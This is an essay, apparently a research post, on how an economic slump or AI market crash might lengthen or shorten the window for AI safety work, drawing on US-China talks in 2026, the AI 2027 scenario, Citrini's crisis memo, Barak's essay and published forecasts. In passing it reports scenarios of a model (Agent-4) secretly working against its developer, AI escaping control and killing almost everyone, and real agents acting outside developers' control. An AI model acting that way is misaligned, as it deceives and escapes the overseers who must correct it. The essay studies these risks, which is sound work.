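If a slump left American AI developers short of money and China looked likely to overtake them, American politicians would be alarmed and could react much as they did to Sputnik. The prospect of falling behind would be the strongest argument for a government rescue, and perhaps for dropping safety rules too. A slump limited to the United States is therefore the most likely kind to start a government-funded race. An AI market crash could stay limited in this way, but a deep American recession would probably spread to China by reducing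 demand for its exports.

A slump in China alone would leave the window unchanged but give American developers a much larger lead, so they could spend a year on safety and still be ahead. Chinese leaders might be willing to negotiate, as Gorbachev was, as long as they did not think the United States was exploiting their weakness. It is less certain that American leaders would use the time for safety. After 1966, the United States used its lead in space to save money. A company with a large lead might also use it to sell products, especially if the government did not require extra testing.

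If both countries suffered at once, the delay would be longest and neither would have to fear the other gaining an advantage. This seems the best situation for an agreement, although past crises that hit many countries together have led to both conflict and cooperation. In the early 1930s governments raised tariffs against one another, but in 2008 and 2009 the leaders of the largest economies, including China and the United States, met several times and promised to support growth and avoid new trade barriers. AI makes cooperation harder, because each government might hope to use new AI to recover first.

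### The agreements of 2026

The United States and China have negotiated about AI through most of 2026. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that they agreed to new talks on AI safety at a summit in Beijing in May. Former American officials told Chow that the talks would help Washington understand China's progress and weaknesses. National security can therefore be a reason to negotiate as well as to race.

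In September Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington and agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the channel to a nuclear hotline. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but that analysts valued the new working groups as a way to stop disputes from escalating. At their next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, the two leaders agreed that a human should always take part in major military decisions that use AI. As of late November, neither government had explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

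None of the published terms limits how capable AI may become or how much compute a developer may use, so these agreements probably don't lengthen the window. The incident channel could improve the effective window, because if one country found that a model had tried to escape its developers' control, the other could learn from the incident and check its own models. That depends on whether governments would report embarrassing failures to a rival.

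The sell-off did not start these negotiations, since the May and September summits both came before the Nasdaq's October record. The Shenzhen meeting fell in the market's worst week, but it continued the earlier talks. The United States also kept competing with China during the sell-off. Three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent compute. On 20 November, the day after the meeting, Bessent said that American developers had to keep their lead to defend the country against dangerous Chinese models.

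A deeper slump could affect the AI talks through trade. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that officials discussed AI during consultations on the economy and trade. The two governments have also proposed tariff cuts on about $30 billion of imports from each other, which the leaders may finalise when they meet in Miami in mid-December. A country in recession has more to gain from lower tariffs, so its leaders have more reason to keep both sets of talks going.

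The United States might also trade away some of its lead in AI. Chinese negotiators could ask for better chips in return for buying American goods, and American chipmakers with unsold stock would have a strong reason to support this. If the United States agreed, its developers would have less time for caution. But China might accept closer inspection of its data centres as part of the deal, and neither country could trust a limit on the most powerful models without some form of inspection.

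## What do published scenarios and forecasts say would happen?

A slump could make an agreement with China more likely while also cutting safety budgets and leaving data centres unfinished. Some writers have tried to follow several such effects at once by writing step-by-step scenarios of how AI would change the economy and how governments would react. These scenarios can show that each event could plausibly lead to the next, but not how likely the whole chain is. Adding detail tends to make a scenario more convincing but less probable. A scenario with ten steps, each with an 80% chance of following from the one before, has about an 11% chance of happening.

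Scenarios are still useful for thinking about timing, because a writer who dates each event has to decide whether mass unemployment comes years or only weeks before the most dangerous AI.

### Job losses in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, as its AI takes over the work of building better AI. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Lawfare that each step was his team's best guess at what would come next.

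In the AI 2027 scenario, American shares gain 30% in 2026. By the end of that year, the job market for new programmers is in turmoil and 10,000 people protest in Washington against AI. OpenBrain, the fictional leading AI company, keeps its strongest models for its own research, which postpones most of the job losses. Its AI overtakes the best human programmers in March 2027, but the company doesn't sell the public a cheap model that can do many office jobs until July. The White House offers job training and unemployment insurance, points to the booming stock market, and concentrates on beating China.

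In AI 2027, a political crisis begins in October, when a whistleblower leaks evidence that OpenBrain's newest model, Agent-4, is secretly working against the company. By then AI does a quarter of the remote jobs that existed in 2024, but it has also created jobs, and unemployment has risen by only one percentage point. Many members of Congress want to stop AI, some because of jobs and others because of the danger. A committee of executives and officials has to decide whether OpenBrain should keep using Agent-4, and the scenario splits into two endings at this point.

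In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue, and superintelligence arrives in December, two months after the leak. People lose their jobs in 2028, but fast-growing tax revenue lets governments support them generously, and they are happy to be replaced. People mock safety researchers because the disasters they predicted haven't happened. In 2030 the AI kills almost everyone. Economic disruption never delays AI development in this ending, and prosperity makes people less cautious.

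In the "slowdown" ending of AI 2027, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down because of public pressure and its members' own fears. OpenBrain brings in several dozen outside safety researchers, which gives it five times as much expertise, and they find enough evidence to shut Agent-4 down. Its replacement is easier to monitor but speeds up AI research only 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4. With five times the expertise and less than a third of the speed, the company can give each step of progress about 17 times as much expert attention. Congress also sends payments to people who have lost their jobs, but these don't improve safety.

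Job losses add to the pressure for a slowdown, but the leak matters more. The public is equally angry before both votes, so anger alone doesn't decide the result.

### How the forecast has held up

By December 2026 American unemployment was 4%, and technology shares had fallen far below their October record instead of ending the year with the huge gains described in *AI 2027*. AI progress has been closer to the scenario. In mid-2026 the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo founded, estimated that progress was about 70% to 90% as fast as in *AI 2027*. The group's biggest error was expecting AI to matter more to the public than it did. That gap may have narrowed since, given how many voters named AI as an important factor in November.

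The forecast dates have moved in both directions. The *AI 2027* team later explained that 2027 had been the most likely single year for AGI, but that their median forecasts were somewhat later. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so good that an AI company would rather dismiss all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. It would arrive in mid-2027 if progress continued at 75% of the pace in *AI 2027*, or in early 2028 at 60%.

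These newer forecasts assume AI advances as fast as technically possible, so they leave out delays from government restrictions and presumably from a financial crash. Anyone who expects a crash would need to add the delay it would cause to the group's dates.

A crash could also distort the forecasts. One of the group's three methods estimates how a leading developer's revenue rises as its models improve, and then what its revenue would be when it has an automated coder. If sales stalled for reasons unrelated to the models, this method would predict the automated coder too late. The group gives more weight to how much AI speeds up programmers, which a slump in sales would not affect directly.

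Kokotajlo's team has since described its preferred future in *AI 2040: Plan A*. As Rodriguez and Cox summarise it, the United States and China make a deal that each can verify, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 after a cautious decade spent on safety. The scenario does not involve a slump. A deal like this would give safety researchers several times as long as a two-year stop in compute growth, for which the earlier estimate was a delay of at most two years.

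### A crisis without an AI slowdown

In February 2026 Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, and the investor Alap Shah published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, a fictional memo to investors dated June 2028. Its preface, reproduced in an OODA Loop article of the same name, calls it "a scenario, not a prediction".

In the memo, AI agents begin replacing office workers in early 2026. Profits and share prices rise, and companies spend the savings on more AI. But the people who lost their jobs stop spending, which hurts the companies that sold to them. Those companies then replace more staff to protect their profits. Invezz's *Citrini research* (2026) describes this as a feedback loop with "no natural brake". By June 2028, unemployment is 10.2% and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, has fallen 38%.

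AI spending can grow in such a crisis even as companies cut total costs. Suppose a company cuts its payroll from $100 million to $80 million and raises its AI budget from $5 million to $15 million. Its total spending falls from $105 million to $95 million, but AI developers receive three times as much from it. The turmoil therefore helps fund more capable AI. AI developers would lose revenue only if many customers went bankrupt, or stopped growing and had few staff left to replace.

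Citrini and Shah wrote for investors and did not consider safety work. If events followed their scenario, tax receipts and many charitable donations would fall while AI spending continued. That combination is close to the worst case for the effective window. Some safety donors would be better off, because owners of AI companies would get much richer.

On the first trading day after the memo's publication, shares fell in several companies that AI hurts in the memo's scenario. American Express lost 7.2%, DoorDash 6.6% and Mastercard 5.8%, while the S&P 500 lost about 1%. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this might be the first market dip partly caused by a self-published work of fiction. A sell-off of this kind doesn't slow AI development, because AI companies can still raise money.

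The memo placed the market's peak in October 2026, and the Nasdaq did set its record that month. The match is probably a coincidence, because shares in the memo fall after mass layoffs have ruined consumers, whereas the real sell-off began with unemployment near 4% and investors worried about interest rates, financing and politics.

Economists quickly attacked the memo. *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the trading firm said the memo ignored basic macroeconomics. In an online discussion of the memo, one reader asked why the Federal Reserve couldn't just create money and give it to people. Others replied that the government knows how to do this, since it sent out payments during the pandemic, but might do too little or act too late. A 5% chance of such a failure would worry an investor.

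Bloch's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Boom* starts from the same premise about AI and reaches the opposite conclusion. Both stories can be internally consistent because they differ on things the premise leaves open, such as what people and governments do with the gains. Their consistency therefore doesn't show which is more likely.

### A "hot mess"

In a July 2026 essay, *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, considered several ways that AI might go badly wrong. He thinks AI will probably turn out well. If it doesn't, he expects a "hot mess", in which many problems combine to cause the disaster.

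In his example, people blame AI for large job losses, whether fairly or not. Public opinion turns against data centres, companies build fewer of them, and compute becomes scarce. Developers reserve what they have for their most profitable customers. Then terrorists use AI in a serious but not catastrophic attack, and the American government panics and stops the public release of new models. After that, only the developers and national-security agencies use the most advanced AI. China starts its own secret programme, each country fears the other, and one of them eventually thinks it has a temporary advantage and is tempted to strike first.

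The turmoil slows AI in this story, at least for a while, because companies build fewer data centres. But the slowdown mostly affects ordinary customers. Once the government has restricted the best models, developers can use the scarce compute to make better AI, and outside safety researchers can no longer test the new models. The window might be slightly longer, but less useful safety work would happen in it.

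Barak also doubts that people would use extra time well. Governments reacted to COVID-19 within weeks but have been slow to act on climate change, and AI risk, like climate change, could be gradual and politically divisive until a disaster happens. He warns that a pause on new models might intensify competition if companies could keep selling old ones, because each would want as many customers as possible before the pause ended. A slump that stopped companies from training new models could have the same effect.

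Several of these events had happened separately by December 2026, though mass unemployment had not caused any of them. Towns had voted against data centres, the Commerce Department had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models for about three weeks, and AI agents had acted outside their developers' control. The American and Chinese governments were also holding talks on AI safety, so this autumn looks less like the start of Barak's secret race.

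### Crashes in official forecasts

Official forecasters treat an AI crash mainly as a danger to the wider economy. In January 2026 the IMF estimated that a moderate fall in AI shares, together with tighter credit, would reduce world growth that year by about 0.4 percentage points. In October 2025 Gita Gopinath, formerly the IMF's second most senior official, calculated that a much larger crash, on the scale of the dot-com collapse, would cost American households more than $20 trillion. The resulting drop in their spending would lower American growth by about two percentage points, before counting any fall in investment.

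The Bank of England uses scenarios to test whether banks could survive a disaster, without implying that one is likely. In its 2025 test, a global supply shock reduced British output by 5% and raised unemployment to 8.5%, and the seven largest lenders all had enough capital to cope. The banks' resilience matters for AI politics because, as Funke and colleagues found, banking crises have moved voters towards extremes much more than ordinary recessions have.

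None of these estimates includes the date of transformative AI. Even Gopinath's figure is for a fall in household spending, which could barely affect AI research if the richest developers kept buying chips. To estimate a delay, forecasters would have to predict how much compute each leading developer could still afford.

### How likely is a depression to derail AI?

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 Is <1% Likely* (2023), Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders estimated a 95% chance that a severe depression would not derail progress toward transformative AI. This was the last of ten conditions they listed for AI that could do nearly all human work cheaply by 2043. They estimated the chance of each condition assuming the earlier ones were true, and multiplied these to get 0.4%. For the depression estimate, they assumed a 0.5% chance of a depression each year, or about 10% over 20 years, and about a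 one-in-two chance that a depression would stop such AI from arriving by 2043.

One critic thought economic derailment was less likely, since published research, patents and the strength of chess programs had not visibly slowed after earlier financial crises. Nanda and Nicholas found that the patent evidence from the 1930s is less reassuring for companies near failing banks. The critic's figure raises the chance of avoiding derailment from 95% to 99%, but the final estimate only from 0.40% to 0.42%. Doubts about algorithms, costs and robots reduce that estimate far more than doubts about the economy.

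The same critic argued that a depression would be much less likely in a world where AI was already doing a fifth of people's work, because the economy would be growing so fast. Citrini and Shah instead assume that AI progress makes a depression more likely by taking away people's incomes. Which view is right depends largely on whether governments get money to people who lose their jobs.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also counted wars, pandemics and regulation as things that could derail AI, but did not separately account for events that might speed it up. A conflict over Taiwan, for example, could lead governments to fund AI heavily. A critic guessed, when one of the two asked for a number, that a Chinese invasion had about a 20% chance of making transformative AI by 2043 more likely. The omission also affects their estimate for depressions, because a government might respond to one by paying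 for data centres.

A forecast for a fixed date is a poor measure of delay. If a depression moved transformative AI from 2028 to 2031, safety researchers would gain three years, but Allyn-Feuer and Sanders would not count that as a derailment because the AI would still arrive before their forecast's cutoff date.

### What happens when the money stops growing?

Kokotajlo has argued that if AI doesn't transform the economy by about 2030, it might take much longer to do so. In a 2025 debate, he said the most expensive training run cost perhaps $5 million in 2020 and that costs had since risen about 300-fold. Another 300-fold rise would bring the cost to $500 billion in 2030, more than technology companies could pay. Progress would then slow even without a crash, because training budgets could no longer grow as fast.

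Developers' total compute spending, of which training runs are only a part, leads to a similar limit. If Anthropic's compute bill, almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, kept growing fourfold a year, it would exceed $600 billion a year by late 2028. In *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*, Kokotajlo gives a 10% to 20% chance that progress will reach a long plateau.

If a slump comes before AI investment reaches its limit, the length of the delay depends partly on whether the slump permanently lowers that limit. Suppose transformative AI requires $200 billion of compute a year, and investors will eventually provide up to $600 billion. A two-year slump would then delay it by about two years, because investors would still provide the money afterwards. But if the slump permanently lowered the limit to $100 billion, developers would have to wait until cheaper chips and better methods made up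 the difference, which could take until long after the economy had recovered.

### Cause, result or neither?

| Work | Source of the turmoil | Effect on the window | Effect on safety work |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, race ending | AI progress | None | Executives overrule the safety team |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | AI progress and a leak | Slightly longer | Five times as much expertise |
| *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* | AI progress | Not considered, but AI spending continues | Not considered |
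| Barak | Job losses blamed on AI | Slower construction, then a secret race | Outsiders can't test the best models |
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders | A severe depression | Might last beyond 2043 | Not considered |
| Kokotajlo on spending | Budgets reach their limit | Possibly many years longer | Not considered |
| IMF | A fall in AI shares | Not considered | Not considered |

Forecasters expect a delay if a shortage of money or a depression comes first, but they don't consider whether safety researchers would keep their jobs. In scenarios where AI progress comes first, the turmoil causes little or no delay unless politicians act. The forecasts in the AI Futures Project's updates omit turmoil. None of these works examines how an AI market crash would affect safety organisations' budgets, so Todd's warning about donors is more relevant to that question than any of the longer scenarios.

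### Why turmoil caused by AI comes late

AI can cause mass unemployment only once it can do many people's jobs, and there are further delays before politicians respond. Developers may use their best models internally for months before selling them. Employers then need time to reorganise, and new jobs hide some of the losses. In *AI 2027*, the public outcry begins seven months after AI surpasses the best programmers and two months before superintelligence. By comparison, the fastest of the American financial laws described earlier passed 28 months after share prices peaked.

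In his first update of 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for an automated coder was mid-2028, which is also when unemployment passes 10% in *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*. If both were right, Congress would start dealing with mass unemployment just as AI became able to replace the programmers who build it. A loss of investment would also come too late to matter much.

People can fear job losses before they happen. Share prices fell in February 2026 because of unemployment that was only imagined, and voters were already worried about AI in November, when unemployment was low. Politicians could use that worry to pass safety laws early enough for the laws to work.

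Job losses would also come well before transformative AI if progress slowed down, because businesses can take years to make full use of existing models. If AI reached the plateau that Kokotajlo considers possible, unemployment could keep rising while the most dangerous systems were still a decade away. That would leave plenty of time to pass new laws after AI caused turmoil, but safety researchers would have to keep their funding through a long period when their warnings seemed exaggerated.

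If Bostrom is right that safety work is most productive once researchers can study very advanced systems, a few months' delay from a crisis just before transformative AI could help more than a year's delay now. The slowdown ending of AI 2027 depends on this kind of study, since the new researchers expose Agent-4 by questioning isolated copies of it. But someone has to decide to stop development, and a government trying to replace millions of lost incomes may be reluctant to restrict an industry it relies on for tax revenue.

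The sooner transformative AI arrives, the less likely a recession with other causes is to come first. The United States has entered a recession about every six and a half years since the late 1940s. At that rate, the chance that one will begin is about 54% over five years, but only about 21% over 18 months.
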